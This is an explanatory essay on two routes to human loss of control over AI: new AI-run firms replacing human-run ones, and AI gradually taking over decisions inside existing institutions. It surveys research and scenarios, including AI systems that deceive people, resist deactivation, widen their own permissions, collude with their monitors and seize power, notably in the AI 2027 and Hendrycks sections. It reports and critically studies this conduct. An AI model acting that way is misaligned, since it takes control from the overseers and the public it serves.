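# Replacement and incremental modification: two ways humans could lose control to AI

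## What losing human control means, and two ways it could happen

"Loss of control" over artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that the people who operate an AI system can no longer restrain it. A wider concern is that people could lose the ability to steer their economy and government, even if no single AI system broke free, because AI had taken over the work and decisions inside companies, ministries and other institutions. This could happen in two ways. New organisations run by AI could emerge alongside human-run ones and take over their work, or existing organisations could keep their names and legal forms while AI takes over within them.

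### Control and its loss

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature on losing control leaves control itself undefined. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would be met anyway, such as the sun rising. This definition emphasises what people can get done more than what they can command. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, for example, still goes hungry. Control in this sense requires the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and an organisation whose parts work towards roughly the same goals as the whole. If any of these four fails, people can lose control without AI gaining it. For instance, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence becomes less able to decide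 cases, even though no AI system has become more able to decide them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the idea to whole societies. In their terms, human control is people's practical ability, through institutions, to set goals, contest decisions and reverse arrangements. It does not require anyone to supervise every decision or understand every machine. Disempowerment is the loss of that ability, and it is permanent when there is no realistic way to restore control.

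Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation meets that last condition. A country whose tax office has run on AI for ten years has only delegated a task if it still has officials who know the work and a parliament able to order a change. It has done more than delegate if the officials have retired, nobody can reconstruct the procedures and no government could survive the interruption a change would cause, even if the law has not changed. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a permanently disempowered population could be large, healthy and prosperous.

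David Manheim has objected that talk of losing control presupposes a control that people may not have today. In a liberal democracy, laws and procedures prevent a majority of citizens from ensuring that a particular company switches off a data centre, and even a supermajority could not make it happen quickly. Companies already ignore laws and power is already concentrated, for reasons that have had little to do with AI. Chin and colleagues cite a blunter version of the objection, that people never had control and so cannot lose it. They also discuss social theorists who deny that anyone can control a complex social system from outside. They reply that setting rules and incentives that reliably move a system towards a goal counts as control, though an imperfect kind.

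Manheim's objection refutes the definition of control on which whatever the majority wants will happen. It doesn't refute a weaker definition, on which people have control to the extent that they can change what their institutions do. Voters who care enough can elect legislators who change the law, courts can halt a project, and shareholders can dismiss a board. These means work slowly and people share them very unequally, but people operate all of them. On this definition, control comes in degrees, and people are disempowered when they can steer less through their institutions than they could before.

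It also matters who "people" are. Chin and colleagues insist that any claim about control specify who has it and at what level, since a minister can lose control of a department while voters keep control of the government. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three losses. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is damage to their capacity to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense under one human dictator, although nearly everyone would have lost a great deal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, examines the disempowerment of individuals rather than humanity. It covers particular situations, such as a chatbot distorting someone's picture of reality, and distinguishes them from structural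 and more permanent disempowerment.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Wealth and concentrated power already limit what most people can steer. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could reduce human influence further. Much of the later debate starts from their argument, which they restated for the machine-learning conference ICML in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and newspapers and film studios need audiences as well as people to make what the audiences want. This need has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, alongside explicit instruments such as voting and consumer choice. AI that does the same things better or more cheaply removes the need.

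Kulveit and colleagues argue that incentives would then erode human influence further. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure that its citizens have a say. Managers and officials come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose their positions to those who do not. A government might try to protect human jobs by law, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing income on influencing both the government and public opinion. People's loss of influence in one domain therefore makes it harder to defend their influence in another. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, so Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

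This argument is about incentives, and its strength depends on how far institutions treat people well because they need them. In their summary for lay readers, Kulveit and colleagues claim that this need alone has kept societies aligned with human interests. The weaker claim, that it has often helped, is easier to defend. States support pensioners and severely disabled people, whose labour they do not need, which suggests that votes, law and moral conviction matter too. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same states depend on everyone else's labour, and no modern state has yet had to do without it.

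*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as it stands. It argues that handing decisions to AI that faithfully serves people need not be bad, and could even increase their effective control, as a good lawyer increases a client's. It does think one version of the argument deserves some consideration, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. The disagreement is largely about what happens after the handover. A client can dismiss a lawyer, and the comparison holds as long as people can still judge the advice they get and find someone else to act for them.

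### One insurer, two endings

Take an imaginary home insurer with two thousand employees, a licence, a board and half a million policies.

In one possible future for the insurer, a new company obtains a licence and sells the same cover. AI does all the new company's work, including setting prices, answering customers, assessing damage from photographs, paying claims and investing the premiums, so it is an AI-only firm, whoever owns it. With no salaries to pay, it can charge less, and policyholders switch when their contracts come up for renewal. The old insurer's managers can still overrule any decision their company makes, but they have less to decide each year as it loses customers, and eventually they sell the remaining policies and close. This is replacement, in which new AI-run organisations take over the functions of human-run ones, and the human-run ones shrink or close.

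In the other version, called modification, an existing institution keeps its name and legal form while AI takes over its work and decisions step by step. The insurer first hands its claims to AI, which settles them faster, and keeps a few adjusters for disputes. Some years later it hands over underwriting, the choice of which risks to accept and at what price. AI then takes over management, preparing the budget, the strategy and the board papers, which the directors approve because nobody is left who could draft an alternative. The company still has the same name, licence, contracts and board. The directors keep their formal authority, the legal right to decide, but they have lost most of their real influence over what the company does.

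Humans lose control when most insurers, banks and public offices have changed in the same way as these two companies and people can no longer reverse it. Neither company's change amounts to disempowerment by itself, because its owners could hire people again and a legislature could require human adjusters.

Real cases will often mix the two. An insurer that faces an AI-only competitor may automate to survive, so that both processes run in the same market. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If so, an old insurer that has come to combine people and AI may drive its all-human rivals out of business well before any AI-only firm appears. How to classify such cases depends on whether a new organisation or the old one ends up doing the job.

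### Speed and intent are separate matters

Humans could lose control through either replacement or modification suddenly or gradually, and with or without an AI that seeks power. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks and treats intent as its own dimension. Intent there mostly separates misuse from accident, which is not quite the same as asking whether an AI system seeks power, but it is still useful here to consider that question separately from speed.

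Incremental modification can move an organization's work to AI quickly. *machine organizations* (2026), a forum post on AI companies that automate their own staff, uses figures from the AI developer OpenAI to estimate that machines now supply over three quarters of the researcher time there, up from half in June. To customers and investors, it was still the same company. The estimate counts the working days of AI agents, which are not directly comparable to human ones, and it doesn't measure who makes decisions, such as which direction the research takes.

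Replacement can be slow. Life insurance contracts, for example, run for decades, and customers who would lose by switching tend to stay. New AI-only insurers might win nearly all new business while the old companies kept serving their existing policyholders for another thirty years.

Power-seeking is possible on both paths as well. Bales sets out the usual argument that a system pursuing goals has reason to acquire money and other resources, since these help with almost any goal, but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. *Machine organizations* describes three ways an AI company could come under the control of its own model. A rogue model could seize the company; executives could keep their titles while the model does their planning and correspondence; or the board could openly appoint the model as chief executive. All three are modification, since the company continues to exist,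 and only the seizure requires a power-seeking AI. The table gives a case for each combination, all hypothetical except the OpenAI figures.

| | No AI seeks power | An AI seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast replacement** | AI-only home insurers win most policies within two yearly renewals | A very capable AI founds companies, buys up computing and energy, and outbuilds human industry within months |
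| **Slow replacement** | AI-only life insurers take the new business while old firms serve their last customers for decades | AI-run trading firms lawfully pile up money over decades, for purposes of their own |
| **Fast modification** | The machine share of researcher time at OpenAI passes from half to over three quarters within months | A rogue model seizes the company that made it |
| **Slow modification** | An insurer automates claims, then underwriting, then management over twenty years | An AI adviser in a ministry favours, year after year, the appointments and software that widen its own permissions |

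Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divides the risks differently, into "decisive" and "accumulative". A decisive risk is one of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or damages its potential beyond recovery. It comes from one superintelligent system, develops by straight acceleration and does damage everywhere at once. An accumulative risk comes from many ordinary systems, which cause smaller disruptions that spread through particular clusters of institutions and make one another worse. These disruptions slowly weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and distrust have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents.

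Decisive risk fits best in the fast rows of the table's right-hand column. Accumulative risk resembles the left-hand column in that no single system is to blame, but Kasirzadeh's pathway needs a trigger and a collapse, while replacement and modification need neither. The insurers in both endings might pay every claim on time, and the better they worked, the less reason anyone would have to take them back. Accumulative risk and loss of control do overlap in a crisis, because a society that no longer has people able to run its insurers or power grids has less to fall back on. Some object that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but much weaker evidence that recovery could become impossible.

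Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that both show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. The expectation of very powerful AI could also set off a major conflict before such AI exists, just as a rumour of insolvency can bring down a sound bank. A gradual process might therefore branch, reverse or jump. Jedlička offers the historical parallels as aids to thought rather than forecasts. They show that resistance could change the course of either path, but not how often it would succeed.

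## How new AI-run organisations could displace human-run ones

When an AI-only home insurer takes a human-run insurer's customers, people lose a company but are still a long way from losing control of their economy. For replacement to go that far, AI-run organisations would have to undercut human-run firms in many markets, put their profits into growth, trade mainly with each other, and eventually do without human workers and customers. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, so the process could stop at any of them.

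### Entering a market and winning customers

An AI-only firm can open only if AI can do all of its work, including tasks that seldom come up. At an insurer, these might include noticing that a popular roofing material is failing across a region, or answering a letter from the regulator that fits no template. A mixed firm can leave such tasks to its human staff, but an AI-only firm has to rely on AI for them, so its prospects depend more on how well AI does its weakest tasks than on its average performance.

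In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI could do. Its staff gave AI models some of their regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That last fault would be serious in a firm without people, where nobody else could catch the mistake. But research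 is harder to specify and check than an insurance claim for a burst pipe, so AI that could not run Epoch might still be able to run an insurer.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, and notes that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

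In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools had few loss-making weeks, though customers could still talk them into bad deals. Models have improved a great deal since then. But a shop that sells mostly to its developer's own staff faces no competitors and little fraud, so even a profitable one would not show that AI could compete in an ordinary market.

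A new AI-run company needs capital, a licence and, in most countries, a human director, because company law does not let an AI system hold the post. Its prices must be low enough to overcome customers' habit of staying with their current supplier. Saving on salaries helps only if the AI agents still do good work when many of them work together.

Incumbents can also respond by adopting the same AI, because most entrants would rent their models from the few developers that serve everyone else. An established insurer can buy that AI and cut its own staff. It has customers and claims records that an entrant lacks, but employment contracts, old software and managers who want to keep their jobs may slow it down. If it adapts in time, the market changes through incremental modification rather than replacement.

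*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups built around AI with others of the same industry and cohort. The sample consists of companies from the startup programme Y Combinator and other American startups that raised their first venture capital between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter. Engineers made up a 13% greater share of their workforce, while the shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors nevertheless valued the two groups about equally.

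These are mixed firms, employing roughly 75 people for every 100 at a comparable startup. Their advantage comes mainly from building AI into what they sell, which Kim and Koning distinguish from giving employees AI tools. Valuations reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so the study does not show that AI-native firms already undercut competitors. The study may also understate what newer entrants can do, since its youngest companies started before the models in Epoch's test existed.

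### Growing without people

An AI-only firm that has won its market still has to earn enough to expand. If several AI-only insurers compete using similar models, prices fall towards costs and policyholders keep most of the savings. The owners may prefer dividends to growth. Expanding in any physical industry also takes land, electricity and machines, which cheap office work does not provide.

AI-run firms would have reason to trade with one another because it would be faster. A builder whose planning department answers within seconds loses time with a supplier that needs a week to approve a quotation. But if people still run the quarry or the port, the firms that depend on it have to wait, however fast their other suppliers are.

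It is harder to see how such firms could do without human customers, because production today serves people, directly or through their governments. AI-run firms could sell one another mines, power stations and robots for a long time, but only if someone kept choosing to build more factories rather than consume more.

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a superintelligent AI makes that choice. The United States and China are in an arms race in 2028 and create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where they waive most regulations and let AI plan production. The American planner is Agent-5, a model built by the fictional company OpenBrain. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Displaced workers come for the high salaries, and Agent-5 directs their building work in detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some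 of the new capacity is used to make weapons and consumer goods, but most is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. A year later only a few niche industries outside the zones still have anything to sell to the robot economy, and most people live on a generous basic income.

The speed of this displacement depends on how fast a robot economy could double in size. The human economy doubles in about twenty years, and the fastest-growing countries have doubled theirs in less than ten. *AI 2027* argues that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself about as fast, and trade with people would speed it up. If it doubled every year, a robot economy that began at one per cent of the size of the human one would overtake it in about seven years. The comparison with a car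 factory is weak, however, because such a factory assembles parts made by thousands of other plants, from materials that others have mined and refined, and all of these would have to double as well. *AI 2027* does make its estimate conditional on raw materials not running out.

*AI 2027* is a story of replacement in the economy, but people in it lose control of their government before the first zone opens. The narrator says December 2027 was the last month in which they had any plausible chance of control. By then Agent-5 is becoming the trusted adviser of most senior officials, who keep their posts and approve nearly everything it recommends. They later grant the permits for the zones on its advice, and the robot factories built there give the AI physical independence. A government that still made its own decisions could refuse such permits, tax the zones or cut off their electricity.

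### When existing companies become the competitors

AI-run organisations could also develop from existing companies. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, managers use software to help run their companies and find that it can direct their staff almost without them. Companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing, make deals faster than anyone else and begin to trade mainly with one another. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls the resulting network, which needs nothing from companies outside it, the "production web".

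People benefit at first because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. Those prices also protect it from legal action, because American courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people agree that the web is working against them, they depend on it too much to stop it. Eventually it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

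Critch tells the story again with engineers automated before managers, and once more with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the banking version, some countries relax their rules to attract the web's companies and boom, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. Critch argues that the order hardly matters as long as competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. This makes the boundary between the two paths less sharp, because modifying some companies can cause others to be replaced. A steelmaker that automates until nobody works there has gone through modification, but a human-run steelmaker next door now faces an AI-run competitor with an established name and customers.

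Competition explains why these companies automate, but not why they stop serving their owners. A fully automated company that faithfully followed its shareholders' wishes could join the same network, work just as fast and pay out its profits. Critch assumes that each company's real objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that people tuned for productive business practices in the early days. The web therefore depends on somewhat misaligned AI as well as market pressure.

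### The argument from selection

Competition itself might produce that misalignment. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues this from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build different models, base new ones on old ones and drop those that sell badly. Hendrycks expects companies to check AI's work carefully at first, stop after months without a correction, and then give it vaguer tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms and countries that resist lose out to those that don't. An AI system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it tends to do better. Hendrycks argues that, over many generations, the most widespread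 systems will be those that deceive people, seek power and resist deactivation.

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z could be a system's readiness to deceive, w is how widely people copy or adopt the system, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive if more deceptive systems spread further. The second term covers changes between a system and its successors, such as those caused by a developer's attempt to train out the deception.

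Lewontin's conditions establish that selection takes place, but its direction depends on the sign of these terms. People breed dogs for tameness, and buyers of AI could likewise favour honest systems. Hendrycks's own list of traits that help an AI system to spread begins with being useful to the user, and then merely appearing useful. Buyers will reward the appearance of usefulness too if they can't tell the difference. The argument is therefore strongest for work that people have trouble checking, such as long-term strategy, and weakest for work whose success or failure soon becomes obvious.

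Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts as selfish, whatever it was designed to do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, extends the term to systems that help people develop AI that is more intelligent but less interpretable. Selfish AI in this broad sense will almost certainly spread, but that is not evidence that deceptive AI will.

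Selection also works only on organisations that can fail, so replacement by competition is more plausible for companies than for governments. An insurer that falls behind goes out of business, but a tax office or court has no rival to replace it. States compete with one another, and Hendrycks counts military rivalry among the competitive pressures, but they rarely disappear and can copy a successful neighbour. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

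### From losing customers to losing control

Bales shows that AI-run firms can gain power without people losing it, because there are two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, and if it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other's loss. Power to do things can grow for everyone involved. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients. Most of what a successful firm gains is power of this second kind. The AI-only insurer's policyholders may have more money to spend, and although the staff of its old competitor have lost their jobs, no one has gained power over them.

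People could still lose out if AI used its growing abilities to acquire power over them, reshape the world in ways that are bad for them, or take resources they need. Bales thinks the worst outcomes depend on strong assumptions. AI systems would need goals that extend far into the future and are never satisfied. For them to rule people by force, force would also have to work better than trade, which is doubtful when people can retaliate with AI of their own. The systems would have to be strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that human labour and resistance no longer matter to them. Bales considers the arguments for such assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

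A violent seizure of power is the extreme case, and *AI 2027* shows how replacement could remove the obstacles to it. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to merge into a single successor, so people have no rival system left to side with. The successor waits until robots can do everything, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. By then it is well above Bales's middle range. It has no use for human labour and little to fear from people, but they are in the way of its expansion and it wants the land. This reason for harming people does not depend on the AI being in the middle range.

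Bales's analysis mostly doesn't cover replacement without a power-seeking AI, because he deliberately leaves out the combined effect of many systems with modest goals. He does mention that such systems, each taking a little, could strip people of resources as locusts strip a field. Thousands of AI-only firms might do this lawfully by outbidding households for electricity and building land, and people who had lost their wages would struggle to compete.

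As long as the government works, though, it can ration electricity, tax the firms and pay people an income. People who are outcompeted lose control only if they can no longer use these powers. In one version of the production web, some people ask officials to close the companies down, but governments find they can't do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

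### Whether ownership would keep people in charge

Even if people no longer work in AI-run firms, they might still own them. Tom Davidson raises this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues (2025). If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition among the systems may push their wages down to the cost of running them. If AI systems still earn a lot, governments can tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson sees no reason why competition should make owners give their property to AI, since an owner who lets AI manage a fortune unsupervised can move as fast as a rival who has given the fortune away.

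Davidson accepts that ownership would be narrow. He worries more about extreme concentration of power among a few people and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than these outcomes. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI could warn them of what was coming.

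This is little comfort to everyone else. Trammell observed in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that an American saving for retirement could not buy a direct share of the AI company xAI, although the sultan of Oman could. Trammell expects full automation to make inequality extreme unless governments tax capital progressively worldwide. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay from December 2024, warns of a static society under a locked-in ruling caste whose members would have less reason than today's elites to care about anyone else. Most people in such a society would have lost control of their economy, even if some humans still controlled it.

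Beren Millidge had already argued, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), that even the owners of capital would lose their position. He compares them to the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, yet within one or two centuries they mattered little, in many countries without any violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and mostly from new firms. Investors could not buy a share of everything then and cannot now, because many of the fastest-growing firms are closed to outsiders or need little outside money. Landlords knew what a field would yield and could charge the farmer nearly all of it, but they did not know what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept what it earned above the rent. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own wealth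 in the same way.

Even small losses then add up. If owners lose a fraction ℓ of their share of all wealth to newcomers in each round of investment, they keep (1 − ℓ)ⁿ of their original share after n rounds. A loss of 1% per round halves their share in 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that incumbents in practice probably keep less than half of the new value, and at a loss of 50% they would have less than 1% of their original share after seven rounds. This calculation assumes that wealth flows only from owners to newcomers. Suppose instead that a tax returns a fraction r of the newcomers' wealth to the original owners each round, and that both groups' wealth grows at the same rate. The owners' share of all wealth then settles at r/(r + ℓ), which is about 17% for a loss of 50% and a tax of 10%, provided the state keeps collecting the tax. Kulveit similarly argues, in a reply to Davidson, that property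 rights and taxes both need a state to enforce them, so more depends on the state.

The parallel with the aristocracy is incomplete because the industrialists who displaced the landowners were people, who could own what they built. AI agents could build up fortunes only if they owned property or controlled it in practice, and Millidge concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to create agents independent of human wishes. He expects such agents to arise from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. If AI owns nothing, the history of the aristocracy suggests that one group of human owners will displace another, which fits Davidson's view that power would stay with some group of people.

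Millidge's last argument applies even if AI owns nothing. Owners have limited power over the managers of their companies, who know far more about the business and give it their full attention, while investors divide theirs among many holdings. In practice, ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. If AI managers thought faster than the owners and ran businesses the owners did not understand, people could lose real authority well before they lost their property. Kulveit compares this to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office. Its distant predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but today the king has almost no say in how the money is used. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers so quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II. Shareholders are a closer parallel in this respect,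 because they have left most decisions to managers without a fight.

Owners could use other AI systems to monitor the managers, and Davidson relies on truthful AI for much the same purpose. This would work only if those systems were capable enough and independent. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has three older models monitor Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third is colluding with it.

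## How existing institutions could change until people no longer steer them

Courts, tax offices and parliaments have no rivals ready to take over their work, so if people lose control of them, it will more likely be through modification than replacement. This can happen without anyone seizing an institution or breaking a law. Political scientists have described how many kinds of institutions change gradually, and economists have modeled how the power to decide can pass from the person who legally holds it to someone who knows more.

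### Four kinds of gradual change

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) distinguishes four kinds of change by what happens to an institution's rules. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, people add new rules on top of or alongside the old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effect is different because circumstances have changed. In conversion, the wording also stays the same, but people interpret and apply it for a new purpose.

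An office that pays unemployment benefits could go through all four kinds of change. Suppose the law requires an official to decide every claim. In displacement, parliament would repeal that requirement and give an AI system's decisions legal force. This would be the most open of the four changes, because members would have to vote on it and newspapers could report it.

With layering, parliament keeps the requirement but lets claimants choose an AI decision within a minute instead of waiting six weeks for an official. Most choose AI, so the office stops recruiting officials. The wait for an official then grows longer, and more claimants choose AI. Mahoney and Thelen describe a similar effect when a government adds vouchers to a system of neighbourhood schools, which keep their rules but may gradually lose pupils and funding.

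Drift happens without any new rule. The office might be legally required to publish the manual its officials follow, so that claimants can check decisions against it. After AI takes over most claims, the office still publishes the manual, but the manual no longer explains the decisions, which now depend on a model's parameters. Politicians can also cause drift deliberately by doing nothing. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party kept its dominance partly by not giving the growing cities more seats in parliament.

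In a hypothetical case of conversion, the law allows officials to use software to "assist" them. Managers first take this to mean arithmetic and record-keeping, but later take it to include drafting the whole decision, which an official then signs.

Displacement in this sense applies to rules and replacement to organisations, but one change can be both. In one of Mahoney and Thelen's examples, markets grow alongside the state-controlled economies of China and Cuba, which weaken as more people leave them for the markets.

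The kind of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can block revisions, and on how much discretion people have in applying the rules.

| | Little discretion in applying the rules | Much discretion in applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block changes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block changes** | Displacement | Conversion |

Even the institutions that people most want to protect are vulnerable to drift. A constitutional court has many defenders who can block an open transfer of its work to AI, but a veto over rule changes does not stop the world around the rules from changing. To counter drift, the defenders have to get new rules passed, which their opponents can block with the same vetoes. Mahoney and Thelen mention monarchies, which turned into vestiges because kings and queens could not defend the old ways as parliaments grew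 stronger.

No rule covers every case, so whoever applies a rule has some discretion to shape it. When the United States Congress created a commission against job discrimination in 1964, it made it weak as a compromise. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the country ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. If AI had applied that law, the AI or whoever wrote its instructions would have had that discretion.

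The people who change an institution may not want the final result. Mahoney and Thelen stress that institutions can change as a by-product of disputes about something else, and a manager who automates claims to meet a budget target is not trying to end human control of the welfare state. Gradual change can also give people more control. In Britain, the aristocracy lost authority during the 20th century, mostly to people whom voters could dismiss. The House of Lords was largely hereditary in 1900, and the new Labour Party wanted to abolish it. Instead, successive governments limited its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000.

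### The East India Company in Bengal

All four kinds of change occurred in Bengal after 1765, when the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the English East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return. At first it abolished nothing. The trading company formally became an official of the empire, adding a new layer on top of the existing administration, and for several years it left most of the collection to the Indian officials already doing it.

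The Company also converted the office to a new purpose. A *diwan* was supposed to raise money for the emperor, but the Company spent much of the revenue on its army and on goods to sell in Britain. In 1772 it displaced the old arrangements by taking over the administration itself and moving the treasury to Calcutta, and around that time it stopped paying the emperor. Meanwhile his sovereignty drifted into a formality. The Company went on minting coins in the name of the emperor Shah Alam until 1835, nearly thirty years after his death. The last emperor kept the title until the British put down the rebellion of 1857 and exiled him to Burma, about ninety years after the emperors had lost any real authority over Bengal's revenue.

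The Company had good reason to keep an emperor, because his grant made its demands for money lawful in the eyes of the people who paid and of other Indian rulers. Mahoney and Thelen call actors who undermine an institution while depending on its survival "parasitic symbionts". A company that supplied a court with AI judgments would be in much the same position. The judgments would be worth little without the court's seal, so the company would want the court to keep its name, judges and good reputation.

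The Bengal case has two weaknesses as a parallel for AI. The Company had beaten the emperor and his allies in battle at Buxar in 1764, so the grant largely formalized control it had already won by force. The emperor also had little power to lose in Bengal, because its governors had ruled almost independently for decades. The case is good evidence that rulers can keep their titles long after losing power, but it doesn't show that power would shift without force.

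### How authority can move without a transfer

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this could happen. A principal, such as a minister, has formal authority, and an agent, such as an official, works for the principal. They face several projects, some of them very harmful, and cannot tell them apart without studying them. The principal learns which project is best with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

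A principal who is informed chooses. If only the agent is informed, the agent recommends a project and the principal approves it, because the alternative is to do nothing or to pick blindly. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent therefore decides in effect with probability

(1 − E)e

If a minister is informed about 60% of decisions (E = 0.6) and an official about 50% (e = 0.5), the minister decides 60% of the time. The official in effect decides when only the official is informed, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%, of the time. In the remaining 20%, nothing happens. If an AI adviser then replaces the official, and the minister receives so many more proposals that he or she can study only a few, E might fall to 0.05 and e rise to 0.95. The AI would in effect decide 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, or 90%, of the time and the minister 5%, even though the minister's legal powers had not changed.

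The minister may still be better off. Let B be the benefit to the minister of the best project, and let α be the probability that the agent's favourite project is also the one the minister would have chosen. If it isn't, assume that the minister gets nothing from it. The minister's expected benefit is then

B × [E + (1 − E)eα]

If the agent's aims match the minister's perfectly, α is 1, and the benefit rises from 0.80B with the official to about 0.95B with the AI. Losing real authority does the minister no harm here, because the AI chooses what the minister would have chosen and leaves fewer problems unattended. If the aims match only half the time, the benefit falls from 0.70B with the official to 0.50B with the AI. The two arrangements are equally good when α is about 0.78. These figures leave out the time and effort of becoming informed, and counting that effort would make delegation more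 attractive.

The model also explains why the minister might stop studying the proposals. An increase in E is worth B(1 − αe) per unit to the minister, since being informed helps only when the agent would have found nothing or chosen badly. With α at 0.9, that value falls from 0.55B with the official to about 0.15B with the AI. A sensible, busy minister then reads less, which lowers E and increases the AI's share of the decisions. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates more real authority, and AI could increase both by producing more proposals and shortening the time to answer them.

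One of their results is that giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative, since employees who expect to be overruled have less reason to look for good ideas. This may not carry over to AI. If an AI system works just as hard when the minister overrules it every week, the minister doesn't need to defer to it to keep it looking for good ideas.

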